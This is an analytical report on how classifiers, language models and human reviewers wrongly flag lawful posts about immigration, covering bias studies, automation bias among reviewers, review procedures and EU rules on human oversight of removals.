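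Chatterjee and colleagues ran a toxicity classifier on the tweets and picked out 163 British and 107 French examples. One French tweet said that Albanian migrants in Montpellier had attacked school students and stabbed a father, and demanded the immediate expulsion of "these thugs". The classifier labelled it a threat, although the violence was in the reported crime and the author demanded deportation. It labelled another tweet an identity attack for saying that France should tell the world, "Migrants, it's over". The researchers didn't check each label against a platform's rules, so the examples can't give an error rate, but they do show that a classifier can confuse a description of violence, or a demand for a policy, with an attack.

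The way software represents text helps explain why lawful posts on immigration are flagged. Many systems convert a post into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (Joh, Li and Hemsley, 2026) compared a sentence claiming that illegal immigration helps the American economy with one claiming that it hurts it. A standard embedding model gave the pair a similarity of 0.864, where 1 is the maximum. The score reflected the shared subject much more than the disagreement.

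Joh and colleagues then tried an embedding model that accepts instructions. The similarity between the two opposing opinions was about 0.96 when they asked for the topic and 0.72 when they asked for the writer's view on illegal immigration, so instructions can help a system tell such opinions apart, at least for this pair. In newer models, the word "immigrants" alone is unlikely to trigger a flag. When Wang and Song compared harmless sentences that differed only in the group they named, most of the differences between groups in wrong flags disappeared.

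Coded terms are harder to classify because an extremist and an ordinary user can mean different things by the same word. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could tell if a word was part of the special language of two forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynistic Incels. When example posts were added to the prompt, the models usually recognized more coded terms (higher recall) but also mistook more ordinary words for them (lower precision). *IYKYK* suggests that naming the forum as the source of the posts may have made the models more likely to link a word to the group.

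The models also had to define the terms, and they often wrongly defined words with more than one meaning when the prompt gave little context. "Fob", for instance, is an insult for immigrants but can also mean a key fob. More example posts usually helped, but not always. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts supplied with it were about real helicopters.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably recognize more of the vocabulary. Even if a model recognized every term's extremist meaning, that wouldn't establish what a particular user meant, because a slogan can start in an extremist movement and later become a demand that ordinary voters make openly.

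### "Migrants" and "some migrants"

People who post about migrants rarely say how many they mean. "Migrants are sleeping in the station" plainly refers to some migrants, while "migrants are criminals" sounds like a claim about most or all of them, though the grammar is much the same. How many people a claim covers can decide whether a post breaks a rule. Meta, for example, tests whether an accusation covers more than half of a group.

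Limiting a complaint to some immigrants doesn't always keep a classifier from flagging the post. In one of the French tweets, the writer praised their parents' generation for learning French, obeying the law and working, but complained that "a certain immigration" now comes to deal drugs and assault women, and called for those people to be sent home. The classifier labelled the tweet obscene, probably because it contained the word "shit", which is French slang for hashish.

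Newer models are also inconsistent in judging whether a sentence is about a few individuals or a whole group. Wang and Song gave them sentences that were identical except for which of seven groups they named. DeepSeek Flash treated "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal dislike, but treated the same words about trans people as hatred of a group, although "these" could refer to a few individuals in either sentence. Mistaking group hatred for personal dislike leaves attacks online, but the same ambiguity can cause a wrong flag when somebody writes angrily about "these migrants" and means a gang in that day's news.

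### Whose labels the model learns

A classifier learns from its annotators' labels, so it can learn to flag lawful opinions that they considered extremist. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with posts in English, French and Arabic. It defined radical content as expressing a radical perspective opposing a political, social or religious system. That definition could include a peaceful demand to abolish asylum or borders. Its six-level scale ran from neutral through "expression of radical views" to calls for action against others.

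A contractor labelled the posts, then two trained linguists labelled the French posts and a large sample of the English ones. Agreement on the level of radicalization was moderate in French (Fleiss' kappa of 0.50) and lower in English (0.26). The researchers deliberately left the linguists room for personal interpretation, so stricter instructions would probably have increased agreement. Both linguists were native French speakers, which may have contributed to the lower English figure.

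These differences affected the models' measured performance. For the French posts, the researchers trained a model on the contractor's labels for how strongly a post called for action. They measured it with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each level and then averages the levels. On the same test posts, the model scored about 66 out of 100 against the contractor's labels but 53 against the majority of the three annotators. A model trained on an unusually strict annotator's labels could therefore flag lawful opinions.

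Differing definitions can cause the same problem even when annotators agree. HateCheck classifies "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as hateful. Another of the four models, Hy4 Preview, labeled it political commentary, so Wang and Song counted its answer as a missed attack. Under Meta's rules, which don't protect migrants from calls for exclusion, that answer would probably have been right.

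HateDay also defined hate more broadly than many platforms' rules do, because it counted political groups as possible targets. Its examples include "Greens are vermin", and attacks on political groups made up as much as 66% of the German hate. If a platform whose rules don't protect party supporters adopted a classifier trained on those labels, it would remove abuse that its rules allow. This is a real risk because much of the argument over asylum is about parties. The broader definition also makes HateDay's 9.4% harder to interpret, since some of the classifiers were trained on a narrower definition than the annotators applied.

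### A prompt told to spare ordinary criticism

A platform might try to avoid these mistakes by telling a model in plain language not to flag political criticism. Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek (2026) did this on a large scale in *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives*. They gathered 1,255,895 posts from January and February 2025, around the German federal election. About two-thirds came from X, most of the rest from Reddit, and about 64,000 from Telegram. Four-fifths were in German. The posts aren't a cross-section of German opinion, because the researchers searched mainly for politicians and parties, and many of the Telegram groups they included spread right-wing conspiracy theories.

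One filter used Qwen3.5, an open language model, to find the storylines of foreign influence campaigns and separate them from legitimate criticism. A detailed prompt told the model to act as a threat-intelligence analyst and flag only posts that matched at least one theme from documented campaigns, such as blaming refugees for instability or claiming a threat to national identity. The prompt also told it not to flag normal criticism of the government, scepticism about policies or personal economic frustration.

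To check the filter, the researchers randomly chose 100 flagged posts and 100 unflagged ones, and one person labelled all 200 without seeing the model's answers. The rater agreed with 66 of the 100 flags (precision 0.66) and found about six manipulative posts among the 100 unflagged ones (recall 0.92).

About a third of the flags were wrong, despite the instruction not to flag ordinary criticism. The check covered only 100 flagged posts, so the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 75%. The rater could also set aside highly ambiguous posts, which the researchers then replaced. Lawful but radical opinions are often ambiguous, so precision may well be lower across all the posts the filter flags. The recall figure comes from a sample in which half the posts were flagged, and recall could be much lower across the whole collection.

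One of the wrongly flagged posts read, in translation, "I'll only vote for you if #Remigration is included in your campaign platform." Remigration is a far-right slogan for sending large numbers of migrants to their countries of origin. According to the model's explanation, the slogan signalled "identity threat and demographic anxiety", which matched a theme in the prompt. The rater classified the post as a private political opinion. It is a voter's demand to a politician and mentions no plot or hidden agenda.

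A better-worded prompt might have kept this post from being flagged, but the model still couldn't have reliably identified foreign manipulation, which the prompt defined as intentional and coordinated, because it had to judge each post by itself. A paid propagandist and a sincere voter can write the same sentence. To tell them apart, a platform would need other evidence, such as when accounts posted or who controlled them.

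In a second check, the rater saw the model's labels and explanations and found the reasoning sound in 95.5% of cases, which would be 191 of the 200 posts. The rater's own labels had differed from the model's on about 40 posts, so the rater must have accepted the model's explanation for at least 31 of them. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to the unclear boundary between a manipulative narrative and a private populist opinion. It also means that a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a flag is correct.

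### Does clustering remove the mistakes?

Schneider and colleagues accepted low precision because they expected the next step to remove the false positives. They converted each flagged post into an embedding, reduced it to five numbers, and used HDBSCAN to find dense clusters of at least 400 similar posts. The program found 41 clusters and set aside the remaining 29.73% of posts as noise. The researchers argue that wrongly flagged posts will end up in the noise because they don't resemble coordinated campaigns.

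The number of correctly flagged posts in the clusters wasn't reported, so the claim remains untested. The other figures allow almost any outcome. If the check of 200 posts is representative, 660 of every 1,000 flagged posts were flagged correctly and 340 wrongly. Clustering sets aside about 297 of the 1,000 and keeps 703, but the 297 could all be correct flags or all be wrong ones.

| Posts set aside as noise | Wrong flags left in clusters | Precision in clusters |
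|---|---|---|
| Only wrong flags | 43 | 94% |
| Same mix as all flagged posts | 239 | 66% |
| Only correct flags | 340 | 52% |

The researchers hope for the outcome in the top row, but it is unlikely for opinions that many people share. HDBSCAN measures how densely similar posts are packed together, not whether anyone coordinated them. It may well label a misread post about an unusual grievance as noise. During an election campaign, however, hundreds of people might independently demand remigration in nearly the same words, and 400 such posts would be enough to form a cluster. Clustering could therefore remove isolated errors but keep those that repeatedly affect a popular lawful opinion.

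The cluster labels can't settle the matter either. The largest cluster contained 15,379 posts, and its label describes a claim that the government knowingly admits violent migrants and hides their crimes. Another language model wrote that label, using a prompt that required it to name a core claim, an enemy and a manipulative angle, and that defined a narrative as a storyline about a malicious plot. If many of the posts had only blamed border policy for a stabbing, the model would probably still have described a plot. The researchers could test their claim by having people label random posts from each cluster and from the noise.

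Joh and colleagues made a similar assumption in their study of over four million posts on American immigration. Their filter for relevant posts had let in some irrelevant ones, including one about migrating birds, and they expected clustering to remove most of these. Their assumption is more plausible because a post about birds differs from the rest in subject, and a person could easily identify and delete any cluster of such posts. Sincere and manipulative posts about deportation are harder to separate because they have the same subject and often the same wording.

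Schneider and colleagues built their system to map narratives, not to delete posts. They say its most significant limitation may be the blurred line between campaigns and radical personal views. A few misclassified posts would do little harm to a map of narratives, but a platform that used the same filter for automatic removal would delete about 34 legitimate posts for every 66 manipulative ones.

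### Are the mistakes politically uneven?

Critics of immigration often complain that moderation targets their side, and migrants and their supporters complain that it silences theirs. Either group could lose more posts without the system being more error-prone for that group. In this invented example, each group writes 10,000 posts and the classifier finds 80% of the violating ones:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
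|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 320 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong flags | 96 | 99 | 336 |
| All flags | 416 | 179 | 416 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% | 3.4% |

The classifier flags posts from Group A more than twice as often as posts from Group B, but lawful posts from the two groups are equally likely to be flagged. Groups A and C receive the same number of flags, yet a lawful post from Group C is over three times as likely to be flagged as one from Group A. Counts of removed posts or suspended accounts alone therefore can't show whether error rates differ between groups. Someone also has to check which removals were wrong.

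Much of the available evidence concerns flags or removals. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research finding that posts by political conservatives, transgender users and Black users are prone to removal, but that finding doesn't establish how many removals were mistakes. Joh and colleagues used a small language model to score the toxicity of posts from 0 to 100. Posts offering support and resources to immigrants averaged 20, posts about hiring illegal immigrants 57, and a group labelled "Anti-Immigration Sentiment" 71. A system that flagged high scores would mostly flag posts that favour restricting immigration. But the researchers checked the model's scores on a different collection of texts, so the gap could reflect real abuse, a biased model or both.

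Wang, Yu and colleagues came closer to measuring unequal error. They took 5,000 comments that people had labelled harmless and placed a short introduction before each, describing it as part of a discussion. They kept the comment the same and changed only the topic words in the introduction. The table gives the increase in wrong flags, in percentage points, compared with a neutral introduction:

| Words added | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
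|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Democrats | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Republicans | 0.16 | 1.16 | 1.06 |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, mentioning Republicans instead of Democrats would produce about 780 more wrong flags per 100,000 harmless comments. The gap for GPT-4 Turbo was much smaller and could be due to chance. Since the comments were identical, greater hostility in one side's posts can't explain the difference. However, the models are old, and the test covered toxicity in general comments rather than hate speech or extremism in posts about immigration.

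A prompt can also introduce a political slant. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave six models invented personas, then selected the personas at the political extremes. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the amount of content flagged varied with the persona's ideology. On a political task, the models tended to defend their persona's side and understate the harm in posts attacking the other. Platforms are unlikely to give a moderation model a partisan persona, but Schneider and colleagues did give theirs the role of threat analyst, and they didn't report how many harmless posts it would have flagged without that role.

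The choice of model may matter as much as the prompt. Fasching and Lelkes compared their seven models on statements about 125 groups and found that their thresholds for hate speech differed systematically. According to PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies new study reveals*, the same hateful sentence about "woke people" received widely different scores, and one about Christians scored very high on one model and much lower on another. The models' scores were closer for statements about race, gender and sexual orientation. A platform could therefore change which side's posts it flags by switching suppliers. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) concludes that censorship in the deployed systems explains the differences between models better than safety training alone does.

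None of these studies examines lawful posts about immigration separately. No published test seems to compare how often current models wrongly flag lawful posts supporting and opposing immigration under the same rule, so it is unknown which side, if either, the models wrongly flag more often.

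## Whether human reviewers correct wrong flags

In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 2,610 posts that broke the hate-speech rule and 19,942 that didn't. A single reviewer who misjudged a tenth of the posts in each group removed 2,349 that broke the rule and 1,994 that didn't, so 46% of the removals were wrong.

If a post comes down only when two reviewers independently agree, the chance that both wrongly vote to remove an innocent post is 10% of 10%, or 1%. They remove 199 innocent posts and 2,114 violating ones, so only about 9% of removals are wrong. But 496 violating posts stay up, compared with 261 under a single reviewer.

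Nearly all of that improvement depends on the word "independently". Let q be the chance that the second reviewer repeats a mistake the first has made:

innocent posts removed = 19,942 × 0.1 × q

For independent reviewers, q is simply their usual error rate of 10%. The table shows what happens if it is higher.

| Chance of repeating the mistake (q) | Innocent posts removed | Violating posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
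|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 199 | 2,114 | 9% |
| 30% | 598 | 2,166 | 22% |
| 50% | 997 | 2,219 | 31% |
| 100% | 1,994 | 2,349 | 46% |

There seems to be no published estimate of q for posts about immigration, but there are good reasons to think it is well above 10%.

### Why two reviewers make the same mistake

Reviewers at the same company follow the same guidelines. If those guidelines prohibit every use of a slur, every conscientious reviewer will delete a post in which a migrant quotes a slur her landlord used against her, and adding more reviewers won't correct the error.

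Human reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the software they check. Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2024) studied posts on a neighbourhood social network in which people described experiencing racism. Five widely used moderation models and human users both flagged these posts disproportionately often, so someone checking the models' flags might have upheld many of them. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who merely saw such a post removed thought worse of the community and their place in it.

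Reframing the guidelines made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence such posts. This is encouraging, because rewriting a guideline takes little effort and corrects the same mistake for every reviewer at once. But the people flagging posts in the field study were ordinary users, and trained reviewers might respond differently.

Reviewers can agree with each other and still share a bias. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compared how different groups of annotators judged hate against different targets. For some combinations of group and target, annotators agreed strongly (kappa above 0.75) but showed a large bias. For others, they often disagreed, but their errors roughly cancelled out. Choosing reviewers by agreement alone would therefore favor the more biased group.

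Showing reviewers the machine score also makes their judgments less independent of each other. If two reviewers both see that the classifier gave a post 0.95, both have a reason to judge it extremist, and their agreement partly repeats the classifier's result.

### Deference to machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

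If the reviewer in the example accepted even one flag in ten without thinking and judged the rest as before, she would remove 3,789 innocent posts instead of 1,994, and would catch only 26 more violating ones.

Most of the recent experiments on deference use tasks other than moderation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme. In the main test, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from discussions about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York. When annotators could not see GPT-4's suggested labels, a majority of the five chose 40% of them. The figure rose to between 81% and 87% when annotators could see the suggestions, whether or not the screen said they came from AI. The share of suggested labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the screen had already highlighted them.

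The annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions were more confident but no faster. A theme can have several defensible labels, so those who followed GPT-4 weren't necessarily wrong. But five people who had seen the same suggestion no longer provided five separate opinions. If a platform pre-selected "hate speech" on the reviewer's screen and reviewers upheld most flags, that result would partly reflect the effect of the interface.

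*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with right answers. Its 2,784 participants saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions and judged whether the figure an AI had supposedly extracted from each was correct. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the task's rules.

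A wrong flag on an immigration post often resembles those harder errors, because nothing on the screen looks obviously wrong and the reviewer has to know, for instance, that the policy allows people to demand an end to immigration. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

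Of these experiments, the one in *Power Echoes* is closest to moderation. Fifty people judged real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review site. Half saw advice that the researchers had prepared from real moderators' judgments but attributed to AI. The advice made participants less easily swayed by threats or professional jargon. But when a statement cited laws or platform rules, participants who saw the advice were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support the merchant than those who didn't. One participant said that rules must be reliable if the AI had cited them. If a model cites a hate-speech rule when it flags a post about deportation, the citation could influence the reviewer in the same way.

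Professional reviewers may be less deferential than these volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with little knowledge of the task or stake in it. Content reviewers probably fall between the experts and the online workers. They know the rules better than a volunteer does, but a reviewer who handles 100 posts an hour has little time to think about each post.

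### Time pressure and disagreement

At that rate, a reviewer has 36 seconds per post. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 48 seconds checking a single figure, even after practising on three tables. Time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated before the researchers controlled for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics. With those controls, people who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Participants chose their own pace, so we can't infer what would happen if a manager made everyone work twice as fast.

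Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people relied more on a machine's first answer when they had less time to decide. *Power Echoes* cites field studies in which moderators who were under pressure or working with vague policies were stricter with people who wrote bluntly or in everyday language. Hurried reviewers could therefore treat an angry voter more strictly than a politician who makes the same demand in careful prose.

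Reviewers also disagree when they aren't rushed. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes two audits in which Reddit moderators judged comments from large discussion forums. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of the comments in one audit and 13% in the other. Some of this disagreement is useful because it identifies posts that need another look. If only one person reviews each post, the platform can't tell whether a colleague would have left it up.

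### Reviewers' political views

A reviewer's politics probably matter more for posts about immigration than for scams, but there is little direct evidence. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six annotators in Germany labeled TikTok comments by whether they referred to immigrants and, if so, whether the portrayal was negative. The annotators were chosen through a qualification round but not by political orientation, which the paper lists as a limitation. Even if they had been, it would have been hard to separate the effect of politics from personal habits with only six people.

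*Hope vs. Hate* (2025), an American study on a related subject, examined comments on LGBTQ+ news and found that annotators' political leanings affected their disagreements more than their sexual orientation did. Models trained on the labels of Republicans, Democrats or independents reproduced some of these differences.

*Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) found that the probability of saying a false headline should be removed was 0.69 for Democrats and 0.34 for Republicans. But *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that supporters of both parties gave higher priority to removing hate against Black and Jewish people than hate against white people. Most decisions in that study favoured removal for each of the four groups targeted, though roughly 40% to 45% opposed it.

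Posts about immigration can involve both kinds of judgment. Éric Zemmour's clip, for example, combined a hostile metaphor with an inflated population ratio. Reviewers from different parties might agree about the metaphor but disagree about whether the false number is a reason to remove the clip. However, both surveys asked the public what they wanted, but paid reviewers have to apply the company's rules whether or not they like them. Training should reduce partisan disagreement, but vague rules would still allow it.

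A platform could use a model as the second reviewer, but the model wouldn't necessarily be neutral. When Civelli and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with political personas, it flagged more posts as hate speech with left-wing personas than with right-wing ones, whichever side the posts attacked. A model could still be a better check than another human reviewer trained in the same office, as long as its mistakes differ from the first reviewer's.

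### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that requiring human oversight can make a bad system harder to challenge. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or recommend such oversight. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect, because they often miss an algorithm's mistakes or override it when it is right. The requirement still reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a system it couldn't otherwise justify, and blame the employee who approved its output when something goes wrong.

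A platform could similarly use human reviewers to make a classifier with 12% precision seem acceptable. The promise that "a person checks every removal" sounds like a strong safeguard, even if that person has 36 seconds and a screen that recommends deletion.

One reply is that Green's argument fits predictions about defendants better than it fits content moderation, because an official can't check at the time whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas a reviewer can read the post. Tonneau and colleagues also think that multiple independent reviews, training and clear guidelines can minimize the remaining human errors. Even the single reviewer in the example spares 17,948 innocent posts that automatic removal would delete.

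Green could answer that this number assumes 90% accuracy, which the platform would have to prove. He proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm, show evidence that people can oversee it effectively, and submit both to public review before adopting it. The demand for evidence seems right for platforms too, and it needn't be hard to meet. A company could give its reviewers posts with known answers, show half of the reviewers the machine's score, and publish how many posts each group wrongly removed. Poor results would be a reason to improve the review or stop acting on the flags, but they wouldn't by themselves justify letting the classifier delete posts without review.

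### Procedures for catching the errors

The easiest way to reduce deference is to hide the score at the first review. The queue can still use the score to put urgent posts first, but the reviewer decides without seeing it or which rule the post may have broken. She loses a hint that may occasionally help, such as with an unfamiliar coded slur, and she still knows that posts don't reach her at random.

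Adding unflagged posts would make that knowledge less useful. If the platform added one for every ten flagged posts, the 188 hours of reading in the earlier example would grow by about 19. Some of the added posts could be tests with known answers. Tonneau and colleagues planted four tweets that annotators should have marked in every batch of 2,500, and returned the whole batch if an annotator missed any. A platform worried about wrongful removals should also plant innocent posts that look bad, such as ones quoting a slur to condemn it. Schroeder and colleagues' results support hiding machine suggestions, but they come from a task of labelling themes. There seems to be no published test of this with professional hate-speech reviewers.

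A second reviewer catches the first reviewer's slips and personal quirks. The second reviewer has to read only the posts that the first wants to remove, so the work doesn't double. In the example, that is 4,343 posts, or about 36 more hours at 30 seconds each. The outcome is the same as if both had read everything and removed only the posts they agreed on. This shortcut works only because the second review is meant to prevent wrongful removals. To find missed violations as well, someone would have to recheck the 18,209 posts that the first reviewer cleared.

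Koshy and colleagues tested a more selective version in their system for Reddit. A model trained on past decisions predicts each moderator's vote, and the system recommends a panel when it predicts disagreement. In the version they first showed to moderators, people could see how colleagues had voted only after voting themselves. In simulations on a large collection of toxic comments, sending a third of cases to panels gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. For a rule from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, the system needed panels for 60% of cases. The tests measured consistency, though. If every moderator misread a rule in the same way, the model would predict agreement and the system wouldn't recommend a panel.

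Reviewers can resolve the remaining disagreements through discussion. Kong, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Slipping to the Extreme*, had two researchers separately label posts about subjects such as climate change and vaccination. The two agreed on 81% of the labels and discussed the rest. This is practical for researchers, but a platform would have to reserve it for very important posts.

Some mistakes need a reviewer who knows the language or region. Escalation to such specialists is meant for posts whose meaning depends on a dialect, a local event or a coded term. In the Twitter study, agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.64 on tweets from the United States but 0.42 on English-language tweets from anywhere. Local knowledge may explain part of the gap, although different people labelled the two samples.

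*Seeking optimal Human/Machine collaborative practice in antisemitic terminology detection* (Melillo, Emami and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of specialists on coded language. Software proposed 815 terms from posts on far-right sites, and three trained reviewers kept only the 129 that all of them considered relevant. The researchers had also searched for "skype", which some users had adopted as a code word for Jews in 2016. That search produced 45% of the 47,186 posts they collected, but most of those posts were about the video-calling app. A list of coded words, applied without checking what each post meant, would have flagged thousands of posts about the app. The software and the specialists each found terms that the other missed. The experiment tested vocabulary rather than decisions on individual posts.

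Specialists are expensive and often scarce, and a post may never reach one, as happened in Facebook's Urdu queue for likely moderation mistakes. An escalation rule therefore needs a time limit and must say what happens to the post when that limit passes.

A written reason tied to a rule can expose removals based on a general dislike of the post. The reviewer would have to name the group under attack, quote the attacking words and identify the part of the rule those words break. For the German post about "gang rape specialists", she would also have to explain why she thought it meant most immigrants. If each note took 20 seconds, notes for the 4,343 proposed removals would take about 24 hours, and notes for all 22,552 flags about 125 hours.

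The effect of requiring a written reason depends on which decision requires it. Beck and colleagues made half their participants supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and those participants rejected fewer figures, including wrong ones. If reviewers had to explain only why they cleared a flag, they would probably clear fewer innocent posts. Requiring a reason only for removal should lead them to clear more, though some reviewers would then leave up violations to save time. The experiment, which used emissions figures, supports the idea that people choose an option less often when it takes more work, but it didn't test written reasons or moderation.

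Extra checks for candidates and parties address mistakes that are hard to repair, because a post restored after polling day reaches voters too late. A platform could require a senior reviewer and a regional specialist to approve any removal from an official campaign account. Meta's promise of human review within two hours for presidential campaigns' ad accounts in Brazil is a narrow version of this. Few posts would need this review, but staff would have to be available at night and at weekends during a campaign.

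The drawback of an extra check for politicians is that it treats them better than their voters, even though politicians' posts often reach more people and can do more harm. Meta's cross-check programme gives selected prominent users additional review. The Oversight Board found in 2022 that decisions under the programme took more than five days on average, and that violating posts could stay up in the meantime. Basing the extra check on a post's subject and timing would be fairer, because an ordinary user's post about an election would also qualify, but many more posts would then need checking.

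While a case is unclear, a platform can use milder measures, such as showing the post to fewer people or asking its author to clarify it. These make a wrong decision either way less harmful. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reduced visibility to limit exposure to hate without deleting speech. Twitter's policy listed this measure in 2022, but violent hateful tweets got no less early engagement than comparable posts. The researchers had no view counts and measured engagement only in the first ten minutes, so this is weak evidence about whether the measure works when a platform applies it.

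Milder measures than removal, such as reducing a post's reach, can still restrict a lot of lawful speech. In the independent case, the first reviewer votes to remove and the second disagrees on 235 violating posts and 1,795 innocent ones. That ratio, 7.6 innocent posts for each violating one, is the same as among the original flags, so a split vote doesn't make a flagged post more likely to be violating. If the platform reduced the reach of all 2,030, most of the posts affected would be innocent, and their authors might never know. Keeping the restriction short and notifying the author would reduce that harm, but a post about immigration in the last days of a campaign could lose most of its readers with even a day of reduced reach.

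### Explanations shown to reviewers

Reviewers will sometimes want to know why the software flagged a post, especially if they can't see anything wrong with it. Agostina Calabrese and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on professional moderators in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. General explanations didn't speed up the moderators, who often ignored them. Structured explanations reduced decision time by 7.4%, though faster decisions aren't necessarily better. On the 188 hours of reading in the example, that would save about 14 hours, more than a third of the time needed for the second review.

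An explanation can show that a classifier relied on the wrong thing. Revilla, Fernández-de-Retana and colleagues (2026), in *A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis*, trained a system to separate conspiracy theories from ordinary criticism in Telegram messages about Covid-19. The system identifies the entities in a message, such as people and institutions, and estimates how much removing each one would change the prediction. It then keeps only those needed for the label. On average, the researchers could discard about three-quarters of the entities without changing the prediction.

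Revilla and colleagues argue that a flag without an explanation leaves no basis for appeal or oversight. A system that explains its flags might show that the one on Zemmour's clip depended entirely on the word "Africa", which would give a reviewer good reason to reject it. Their own system was highly accurate on Covid messages, but this doesn't establish that its explanations would help reviewers make better decisions about migration.

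Explanations can also persuade reviewers to accept a wrong flag, as may have happened with the rater in the German election study. Beck and colleagues cite research in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was right. A fluent paragraph about "demographic anxiety" may convince a reviewer to accept a flag on what they would otherwise have recognized as a voter asking a candidate for a policy.

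Showing an argument against the expected decision may work better. In *Power Echoes*, supposed AI advice that criticized the opposing side, such as by noting that a merchant's pricing was unclear, raised support for customers by more than nine percentage points. Neither reasons in favour of one side nor a mixture of reasons about both had a significant effect, and participants found the mixture unfocused. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) reports a related benefit for people who write corrective notes on posts. The writers received supportive, neutral or opposing feedback before revising their notes, and 1,354 other people rated notes from before and after the revision.

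A platform could let a reviewer decide first, then show her the best argument for the opposite decision before a removal takes effect. For the post demanding remigration, that argument might be that the writer is addressing a candidate and mentions no plot. This step would take a few more seconds per proposed removal and might catch mistakes that a second reviewer with the same training would repeat. It could also lead reviewers to abandon correct removals. The disputes in *Power Echoes* had no agreed right answers, so the experiment shows that counterarguments change people's minds, but not how often the new decision is better.

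## What the law requires of human review

In most cases, a platform could let software delete every flagged post about immigration without breaking the law in the European Union, Britain or the United States. The clearest requirement for human review is in the EU, and it applies only after a platform deletes a post and the author complains. None of the three jurisdictions requires a platform to hide the classifier's score from reviewers or to have a second reviewer confirm a removal.

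| | Before the platform removes a post | When the author complains to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | No person required | A person must be involved |
| EU, terrorist content regulation | Human oversight of software at some platforms, though perhaps not of each post | Platform must examine the complaint and answer within two weeks |
| UK, Online Safety Act | No person required | Platform must have a complaints procedure, but it needn't involve a person |
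| United States | No person required | No general duty to hear complaints |

### Terrorist content in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) has applied since June 2022 to services that store users' posts and show them to the public. It defines terrorist content as material that incites or solicits terrorist offences, recruits for a terrorist group, gives instructions for making weapons or carrying out attacks, or threatens an attack. Glorifying a past attack can count as incitement if it creates a danger that someone will commit another.

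Article 1(3) excludes from the definition of terrorist content material shared for journalism, research, education, art or countering terrorism, including "polemic or controversial views in the course of public debate". Even without this exclusion, a bare demand to deport every migrant wouldn't meet the definition. The exclusion matters more for borderline posts, such as one that quotes the Christchurch attacker's words about migration to argue against them. The article requires an assessment of the "true purpose" of sharing such material, which a classifier often can't determine from one post. The exclusion applies only to the legal definition, so a platform can accept that a post isn't terrorist content and still delete it under its own rules.

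National authorities can order a platform to remove terrorist content throughout the EU within one hour. The authority may be a court, the police or an administrative body, depending on the country, and it must explain why the material counts as terrorist content. The platform can ask for clarification if the order contains manifest errors or too little information, but otherwise its own reviewers have almost no time to disagree. If the order comes from another country, the authority where the platform is based can check whether it seriously or manifestly breaches the regulation or fundamental rights. If it does, the order loses its legal effect and the platform must restore the post.

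The human oversight safeguard is in a different part of the regulation. An authority can formally find a platform "exposed" to terrorist content, for instance after two final removal orders in a year. The platform must then take measures against such content, but it chooses the measures and cannot be required to use automated tools. If it uses technical measures, Article 5(3) requires effective safeguards against wrongful removal, "in particular through human oversight and verification".

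Article 5(3) comes closest of these provisions to requiring that a person review content before a platform removes it. A platform could argue that it complies by checking samples of what its software deletes. A stricter reading would require someone to confirm each match before deletion. That reading fits the stated purpose better, because a check after deletion can't prevent the deletion. But the article doesn't plainly require individual approval, and it applies only to platforms that an authority has found to be exposed.

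Article 10 lets people complain when a platform removes their posts under these measures. The platform must examine the complaint, restore the post if the removal was unjustified, and tell the author the outcome within two weeks, with reasons if it refuses. The article doesn't specify that a person must decide the complaint.

### The Digital Services Act

When platforms delete immigration posts, they usually do so under their own terms rather than terrorism law. In the EU, the *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers such deletions. The act permits automatic removal, and several of its provisions are written on the assumption that platforms will use it.

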